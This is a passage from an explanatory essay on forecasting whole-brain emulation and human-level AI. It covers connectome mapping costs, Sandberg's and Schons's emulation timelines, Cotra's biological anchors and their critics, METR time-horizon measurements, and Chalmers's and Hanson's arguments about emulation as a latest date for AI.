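The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in about 38 years, or tenfold every 17 years. At that rate, it would reach one cent in the early 2090s. Even a $30 billion project could afford only 35 cents per neuron, which the trend would reach in about 2066. This projection is crude because it relies on two prices for different animals, and automation could make costs fall much faster. But it also starts from the price for small neurons, whereas Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron.

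Proofreading time explains the difference. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, whose branches are much longer. At 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading a whole brain would take about 30 person-years for a fly and 1.4 million for a mouse. The mouse figure is probably too high, because many mouse neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that should take less time.

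Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold by learning which shapes real neurons can have. That would bring 40 hours per neuron down to half an hour. At that rate, a human brain would still take more than 20 million person-years, so proofreading has to become almost fully automatic. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

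Imaging a human brain is a much larger problem than imaging a mouse brain. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. It estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and that the whole project could take 17 years. A human brain has 2,000 to 2,800 times the volume, so imaging it with the same equipment would take 200,000 to 280,000 microscope-years. Finishing within a decade would require at least 20,000 microscopes.

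Storing the scans would also be a problem. At 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per image point, a scan of a cubic millimetre takes up two petabytes, and a scan of a human brain takes up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression methods shrink images by up to 128 times, which would leave about 16 to 22 exabytes. The finished emulation might need only about three petabytes of memory, nearly a million times less than the uncompressed images.

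Schons now thinks that expansion microscopy, protein labels and PATHFINDER could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That would be at least 70 times cheaper than the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate. The saving is a projection, because no one has yet combined these methods to map a whole mammalian brain.

### Sandberg's random scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each simulation drew random values for the main uncertainties and calculated when the last requirement for emulation would be met.

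The program first drew a level of detail, on average around level 5 (electrophysiology), with a typical spread of one level either way. This set the computing power the emulation needed. It then drew a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a curve for the future price of computing. The curves came from historical data and eventually flattened, because physical limits must slow progress at some point. Together, these determined the hardware crossing date.

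For scanning, it picked a year within the next 30 for serious, large-scale research to begin. The time from then to a successful scan averaged about ten years, a guess based on projects such as the sequencing of the human genome. Learning to turn the scan into a working model started in the same year but had a much wider spread of 30 years, because Sandberg considered it the hardest part to predict. Emulation arrived at the latest of the three dates:

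arrival = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

Suppose one draw gave a hardware date of 2050, a scanning date of 2042 and a neuroscience date of 2055. Emulation would arrive in 2055, even if the hardware were ready ten years sooner.

Among the futures in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

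The median date of 2064 leaves out the 20% of futures in which computers never became powerful enough. Including them reduces the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to about 40%, still assuming that emulation is possible in principle. A different set of historical computer prices gave an earlier median, 2059, but a lower chance that emulation ever happens, because hardware never became good enough in 51% of futures. Including those futures, the chance of emulation by 2059 was only about 25%.

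Sandberg called the results largely a combination of his own guesses, and the guess about scanning now looks too optimistic. The model set no limit on the scanning budget and put the expected date of success about a decade after serious work began. With the equipment in the Wellcome Trust's estimate, finishing in a decade would take tens of thousands of microscopes. Large-scale research also started by 2026 in 40% of the model's draws. Unless the mouse projects count, such research hasn't started, so rerunning the model today would remove many of its early dates.

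The model is still useful for showing how much warning people would get, depending on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, emulations of small animals should appear well before human ones. If it is neuroscience, the field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, and by then computers might be cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation.

### Schons's dates and the "few decades" view

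Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly, a zebrafish larva or another animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for around $1 billion and, if that works too, a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

| Forecast | Target | Date | Main assumptions |
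|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Human emulation | 50% by 2064, if it ever arrives | Large-scale scanning research starts by 2044, and computing keeps improving |
| Schons | Fly or zebrafish larva | 2029–2034 | About $100 million and nearly automatic proofreading |
| Schons | Mouse | 2030s, or ten years later | Success with a smaller brain, and $1–10 billion |
| Schons | Human, but no one in particular | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Success with smaller brains, and at least tens of billions of dollars |
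| Allen Institute | Human emulation | "A few decades away" | Continued progress in recording, mapping and modelling |

Schons calls these dates optimistic. His margin of error for the human emulation extends to the late 2090s, and costs could be ten times higher. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so the late-2040s date does not predict when a particular person, such as Ruth Adler, could be uploaded.

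The budget of tens of billions of dollars for the whole project assumes that scanning will become several times cheaper. Schons calculates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices, based on a human brain being 1,000 times the size of a mouse's. That ratio is roughly right for the number of neurons, but the cost of imaging depends on volume, and a human brain has at least 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's.

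The harder assumption to check is that researchers will learn to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Schons expects complete recordings to remain infeasible for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre, so mouse and human emulations will both depend on this method, which he describes as speculative. Cheaper scans would bring human emulation forward only if the method works.

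The Allen Institute's view adds less independent support than it seems to, because its article reports the findings of the 2025 study that Schons led and quotes both Schons and a co-author who works at the institute. The article and the study give the same estimate of three to eight years for small animals. Shiu, whose company announced the fly upload, is another co-author of the study. Their expertise makes the estimates worth taking seriously, but the sources are better treated as one informed group's opinion than as separate forecasts.

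Forecasters can check the small-animal date long before the human one. A successful emulation should predict fly or fish activity that its builders did not use to fit it, respond correctly when they silence particular neurons, and learn. If no laboratory has managed that by 2034, the condition for Schons's mouse and human dates will not have been met.

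## Forecasting task-equivalent AI: training compute and measured performance

Task-equivalent AI is produced by training, so building it doesn't require slicing and scanning a brain. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how much training a capable enough system will take and when someone will be able to pay for it, rather than the cost of mapping a neuron.

For a language model, the amount of training depends on two numbers. Using the model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and learning from the token takes about four more, so:

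training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama-3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below Epoch AI's estimate. This calculation works for models whose developers publish both counts. Nobody knows either count for a system that could do everything people can, so forecasts of such a system again use the brain as a reference point.

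### From one brain to a training run

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Carlsmith's study, circulated the best-known forecast of this kind, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). Her target was "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he mainly meant systems that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

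Cotra's main calculation starts with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. She raised it tenfold, to 10^16, because the first human-designed systems might use computation less efficiently than the brain. She then used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that a network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 300 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Larger networks need more training examples, and in her model the number of examples grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, which gives about 10^13 examples here.

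The last input is the horizon, meaning how much experience the system has to go through before it learns whether it did well. A program that predicts the next word finds out at once. A program that learns to run a company might have to wait months for each lesson. The formula is:

training compute = FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

With a medium horizon of about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds:

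10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP

That training would last ten billion years at the speed of human experience. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, or whether this was the right calculation at all, so she divided her probability among several biological anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns as efficiently as a child growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
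| Neural network, short horizon | Each example lasts seconds to minutes | 3 × 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example lasts hours to days | 3 × 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example lasts weeks to years | 3 × 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Developers have to repeat the computation of all ancestral nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |

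The lifetime figure is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by the 10^9 seconds in about 32 years. It leaves out whatever evolution built into the newborn brain, which the genome anchor is meant to include. That anchor treats the genome's 0.75 gigabytes as the parameters evolution had to find, and uses a long horizon because evolutionary feedback depends on how a whole life turns out. The evolution anchor is based on a population of about 10^21 animals, most of them tiny worms, sustained for a billion years, with each animal performing about 10^4 FLOP/s.

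The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, according to Epoch AI's summary of the model.

To turn these requirements into dates, she projected how much developers would spend on one training run, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are dates when someone could afford the training. In the short run, data or testing might delay developers even if they had the computing power, and in the long run they might find a cheaper method first.

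### An emulation figure in the wrong place

A forecaster could easily make the mistake of using 10^19 FLOP/s, the corrected 2008 requirement for a spiking-network emulation, in Cotra's formula instead of 10^15, because both numbers appear in lists of estimates of "the brain's computing power".

The run-time figure rises by four orders of magnitude. If the ratio of computation to parameters stays the same, the network also has 10,000 times as many parameters, so it needs 10,000^0.8, or about 1,600, times as many examples. Training compute then rises by 7.2 orders of magnitude:

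10^20 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 1.6 × 10^16 ≈ 5 × 10^40 FLOP

This is close to the compute needed to repeat evolution. If performance per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 years and the budget stays fixed, the same mistake delays a run-time crossing date by 23 years but a training date by about 42. Growing budgets and better algorithms shorten both delays.

The 10^19 figure is wrong here because most of it is compute for updating idle synapses, which a trained network doesn't have to do. Converting a run-time estimate to training compute also widens the uncertainty. Every factor of ten in the run-time estimate becomes a factor of about 60 in training compute, so Carlsmith's run-time range of 10^13 to 10^17 becomes a training range that spans seven orders of magnitude.

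### Why 2052 looks too late

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption about algorithms rather than to the comparison with the brain.

Effective compute measures the combined effect of the amount of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the computation to reach the same result, effective compute triples on the same chips. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, including a factor of only 1.3 from better algorithms. According to figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025, the real rate was about 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms.

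Cotra's main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal that nobody can yet measure. Her concern was reasonable, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. She had written in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

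The medium-horizon anchor shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the anchor was ten orders of magnitude away. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that distance in 18 years, and growth of 10.7-fold covers it in less than ten. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would give about eleven. (Cotra's own date for this anchor was later than 18 years out because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

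The published revisions also moved the forecast earlier. By 2022 Cotra's personal median was 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's version gave 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, had argued that an apparently elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. Both criticisms hold up well. Using a range of 1.3 to 3.0 for the rate of algorithmic progress would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

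### Yudkowsky's twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to basing forecasts on the brain at all, even with the correct growth rate. A common form of the objection compares birds with aircraft. An engineer in 1900 could have measured a goose's muscle power exactly and still not known what engine an aeroplane needed, because aeroplanes don't fly by flapping their wings.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, compares forecasts based on the brain's computation to forecasts based on its power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation differently, and that the comparison of computation seems more reasonable only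 because people know less about how brains and chips use it.

He thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing is necessary at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs of the first and almost nothing on the other two. Biology supplies one data point, the amount of computation natural selection used. Human designers should eventually need less, and since knowledge mostly accumulates, he thinks an estimate based on 2020 methods is more likely to be too high than too low.

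Yudkowsky makes an exception for emulation. He could imagine that there would be no easy way to upload a particular person well without simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in extra detail. But he finds it absurd to think that general intelligence needs every one of those flows.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had already defended a more modest reading of the anchors, as a rough latest date for AI. He argued that by the time developers can afford a brute-force method that would probably work, somebody will have used it or found something cheaper. He later responded to Yudkowsky's argument about power consumption. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved reliably as its power use rose, and if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power. He thought computation came much closer to meeting conditions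 like these.

Yudkowsky replied to the bounding argument that the brute-force method might not work. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3, behaving like the then-hypothetical GPT-4 "but not much better".

Developers have since tested part of this. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and 500 times the lifetime anchor, and models are now far more capable than GPT-4. That counts against Yudkowsky's guess, but not decisively, because nobody has trained a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and from letting models reason at length before answering. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that several training runs much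 bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

He was more right about the general trend than about the details. To illustrate how methods come to need less computation, he chose mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters at a time, but said he didn't expect them to succeed. Kimi K2.5 is such a network. But Cotra's model did include an allowance for algorithmic improvements like this, though it was too small.

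If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP by 2020 standards. The short-horizon anchor is about 25 times higher, a gap that growth of 10.7-fold a year would close in 17 months, around the end of 2026. Karnofsky's reading of the anchors as giving a latest date is easily consistent with this estimate, but it would have been consistent with almost any early success, because a latest date can be proved wrong only if it passes without the predicted AI. His own median at the time, about 2060, now looks very late.

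Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example, which is different from the length of task a finished system can manage. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it considers the shortest anchor ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and yet isn't human-level. Language models get most of their feedback one token at a time, yet they have completed tasks that take people days. If anything, this is evidence that long tasks don't always require long training examples.

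### What researchers expected in 2023

Forecasters can survey AI researchers instead of basing their estimates on the brain. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

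The median forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are 69 years apart, although the first seems to bring about the second. An accountant's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than an accountant could also do the job. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether firms or regulators would let them, so slow adoption can't explain the gap if respondents read the wording carefully. Perhaps they didn't. They may have pictured surgeons and judges when they read "occupation", and something a program could do on a screen when they read "task".

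The answers also changed over time. In 2022, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164, which are 13 and 48 years later than the 2023 medians. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which is a good reason to change a forecast, but the size of the shift suggests that few respondents had a worked-out view to begin with. The 2023 medians are best read as a record of opinion before most of the progress described below.

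### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures what existing systems can do and tracks how this changes over time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. AI models try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

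An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two points fix the curve:

chance of success ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 17.4 hours)^0.8)

This gives a success rate of about 34% for a task that takes a person 40 hours, and 99% only for tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the last figure is an extrapolation. It still shows why a horizon of two working days doesn't mean two days of dependable work.

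Performance also varies a lot around the average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

ryan_greenblatt reports that horizons doubled about every 210 days over the longer record and every 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she conceded that her guess already looked much too low, since Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

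By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

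The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error has a small effect on forecast dates, because horizons currently grow by a factor of 2.3 in just over four months.

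A 2,000-hour working year is 5.6 doublings longer than a 40-hour week. Those doublings would take until about mid-2028 at 3.6 months each, or until early 2030 at the older pace of seven months each. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, used the same fast trend to support a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence, but it also forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

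Turning such a date into a forecast of human-level AI also requires assuming that success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. METR itself warns against this. Its tasks have clear instructions and most can be scored automatically, whereas some of Adler's clients bring half the documents and change their minds. METR's human testers also lack the background a regular employee has, and horizons in other fields could differ by several orders of magnitude.

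### Strong on tests, weaker on judgement

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is useful for comparing models and spotting changes in the pace of progress, but no point on the scale marks human level.

Epoch AI also tried the models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

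METR found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their evaluation designs are improving, though, and METR rated the best "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much less well when nobody will know for months whether a decision was right.

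Gaps like these may not affect the date much if AI speeds up the research that would close them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is already happening. Cotra (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued.

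Cotra argues that researchers must be getting far more than a twofold boost. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

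In 2020 the same forecaster's model put the median more than three decades away. Her new argument deserves attention because it rests on observed progress instead of a guess about brains, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The extrapolation also assumes that faster progress on measurable work also brings better judgement, and METR's other November results give some reason to doubt that.

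### What would count as success

Two forecasters who agree about the technology can give dates decades apart because they are answering different questions, as the 2023 survey showed. Forecasting websites try to avoid this by fixing the tests in advance. Metaculus, for example, has run one question on the first "weakly general" AI and another on the first general AI.

| Forecast | What has to happen |
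|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | Someone can afford to train a transformative system |
| 2023 survey, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and explores an old video game |
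| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, averages 90% on an exam covering 57 subjects, and solves interview-level programming problems |
| METR's time horizon | A model is as likely as not to complete a software task of a given length |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | AI plausibly makes capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before it |

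Precise tests make a question easier to settle, but they may stop measuring what people wanted to know. A developer today could train a system to play the video game in the "weakly general" question without making it more useful at work, though in 2020 it was reasonable to think that a program able to do all four of the question's tasks would be broadly intelligent. The general-AI question has the reverse problem because it includes a model car task. Software could take over the work of every accounting firm in the country and still fail because it lacked good robotic hands.

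The survey's wording sets the highest standard, since a single task that machines do worse, or at greater cost, would delay the date. Anthropic's threshold doesn't mention people, so a company could cross it with systems that still fall short of people on work that takes judgement, and Cotra thinks Anthropic already has.

None of these questions requires a system to work like a brain, and a perfect emulation of one person could fail most of them. Ruth Adler's upload would easily pass the Turing test. But Adler herself would not average 90% across 57 subjects that include law, medicine and physics, so her upload probably wouldn't reach that score.

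## Whether emulation sets a latest date for human-level AI

A working upload of Ruth Adler might fail a 57-subject exam, but it could prepare a tax return. This suggests that the arrival of whole-brain emulation could set a latest date for task-equivalent AI. If engineers can emulate a competent adult by some year, then by that year a machine can do what a competent adult does, even if every other approach to AI has failed.

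*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the underlying argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a ban. He argued that AI will come, but he didn't use emulation to date it. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

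A forecaster needs a claim about dates, which follows if a good enough emulation counts as a human-level machine:

chance of a human-level machine by year t ≥ chance of a good enough emulation by year t

Sandberg's simulation gave about a 40% chance of human emulation by 2064, allowing for the possibility that computers never become powerful enough. Anyone who accepts that figure, and thinks the emulations would be good enough to count as human-level, should put the chance of a human-level machine by 2064 at 40% or more. If only three-quarters of those emulations would be good enough, the minimum falls to 30%. This provides a check on whether someone's forecasts are consistent, but it doesn't strictly set a latest date, because emulation might never arrive.

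The inequality also sets no latest date for human-level trained software. If the first human-level machine is an emulation, programs trained in the usual way could still be decades behind.

### Is the brain a machine?

Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that every organ, including the brain, appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws. The philosopher J. R. Lucas disagreed. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Lucas thought that people could see the truth of statements that a given machine could not prove. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

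Chalmers replies that an artificial system doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. This reply preserves the argument that AI is possible, but it wouldn't help forecasts based on hardware trends, because FLOP/s measure only the performance of ordinary computers. Most forecasts of emulation therefore need the stronger premise that a digital computer can reproduce the brain's activity.

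A nonphysical mind that influenced behaviour would be a more serious problem, because nobody knows whether engineers could copy it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, sees little evidence of such influence but doesn't consider the matter settled.

### Can people emulate it?

The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's microscopic physics closely enough emulates the machine. That is an argument about what is possible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking every molecule in a brain is 10^43 FLOP/s. If each operation erased eight bits, Landauer's principle sets the minimum power at body temperature:

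10^43 × 8 × 3 × 10^−21 joules ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 watts

This is more than a million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Computers that erase almost no information could avoid the limit, but they are still experimental. In practice, the premise therefore depends on scale separation, meaning that emulation has to work at a much coarser level than the one at which physics guarantees it. Many neuroscientists think it probably does, but nobody has shown this for a whole brain.

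The appeal to physics also assumes that the data can be obtained. The laws of physics determine how a brain's state changes over time, but a simulation also needs the starting state. No known method can read petabytes of wiring from a living brain, and slicing a dead brain to scan it destroys it. If a team later realized it had failed to record an important protein, it couldn't scan the same brain again.

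The latest-date argument does not require a copy of a specific person, so the builders could fill gaps in a scan with typical tissue. But an emulation that combined data from many people, as Schons expects the first human ones to do, might not inherit any one donor's knowledge of tax law, because the connections that hold it probably differ from person to person. The emulation might have to be taught such skills after it was built.

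### Slow, expensive and uneducated emulations

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, which also suits forecasts of task performance. He also treats speed as separate from intelligence, so an emulation that takes a week to answer a simple question could still count as AI by his definition, though an employer would not consider it equivalent to a human worker.

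Therefore, whether the third premise holds depends on the test. The table applies three standards to emulations that each reproduce the brain's workings to some degree.

| Emulation | As intelligent as an average human | Does Adler's job at her pace | Does every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn | After growing up | After growing up and training | No |
| An adult with frozen synapses | Doubtful | No | No |
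| An adult at a hundredth of normal speed | Yes | No | No |
| An accountant at normal speed, for $40,000 an hour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheap emulations of the best people in every field | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

The last column gives the standard from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Even an emulation of the best surgeon might not meet it, because an exact copy would perform only as well as the original and would need robotic hands.

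If the first emulation were of a newborn, its childhood would delay human-level AI by about two decades. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes instead that the first scans will be of people at the peak of their careers. It also points out that one emulation can train for a job and then be copied many times, which spreads the cost of training over the whole workforce.

Under this argument, a date for the first emulation is a latest date for human-level AI but not for superintelligence. Chalmers observes that emulating brains more accurately does not, beyond a certain point, produce more intelligent systems. Emulated researchers might later build something smarter or learn to modify themselves.

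### Why the converse fails

The arrival of human-level AI would not set a latest date for emulation. Developers could train a system that did every job in the economy without mapping any neurons. If such a system arrived in 2030, emulation might follow in 2032 or 2100, or never. A proof that emulation is impossible would not rule out human-level AI either. In a separate argument that doesn't mention emulation, Chalmers reasons that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

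### Hanson's case for emulations first

Most forecasters now expect trained AI to reach human level before brain emulations ("ems") do. Hanson is the best-known exception. *The Age of Em* predicts that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, and that ems could be cheap within perhaps a century. Most of the book, though, describes the society that would follow. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that it analyses what the world would look like if ems were the first cheap human-level AI, so the detail of its description is not evidence that ems will be first.

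One of Hanson's reasons comes from asking AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level abilities it had covered in that time. In his talk *The Age of Em*, he says they typically answered 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At those rates, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

This calculation was always shaky, because nobody has defined the distance and so nobody can measure a percentage of it. It also assumes that progress will continue at the pace the researchers remembered. Since then, language models have gone from writing plausible paragraphs to finishing software tasks that take people days. Progress in that field has clearly been faster than 5% or 10% every 20 years, though it may not have been in others.

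Hanson gave his other, better reason when explaining his side of an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox about which kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will dominate first. He compared minds to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have built up so much detail suited to their surroundings that people nearly always adapt an existing one instead of designing another from scratch. The economy has adapted to human minds in the same way. An em would inherit all of that detail, whereas the designers of an artificial mind would have to reinvent it.

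Like an emulation, a language model inherits a great deal from people, but it does so by learning from what they have written. It picks up their languages, legal codes and programming habits without anyone having to work these out by hand. Hanson was probably right that inheriting this detail is a large advantage, but the detail has been much easier to get from text than from brain tissue.

The terms of the bet show how hard it is to say which kind came first. The two men will settle it when human-level machines first control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting people's brains as computing power. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund has become by then. Hanson wins if the dominant machines are closer to an emulation of the cell connections in one particular brain, and Fox wins if they are closer to the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's language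 models are clearly at Fox's end of that scale, even though they learn from human writing.

Hanson has kept to his view. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. After language models became well known, he gave a median estimate of roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language-model AI to reach human level first. His main evidence was that AI earned a tiny share of what the economy pays for work, and that this share had risen very slowly. But income lags ability, since firms can't pay for a system until someone has built it and found a use for it.

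His dates are hard to reconcile. If ems count as human-level AI and are more likely than not to arrive within a century of 2016, the median date for human-level AI can't be later than 2116. His dates are consistent only if he gave ems less than an even chance of arriving by then, or later pushed back his date for ems.

Matthew Barnett made a similar bet against Hanson and asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus who would win. In autumn 2024, the 71 forecasters who had answered his question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance.

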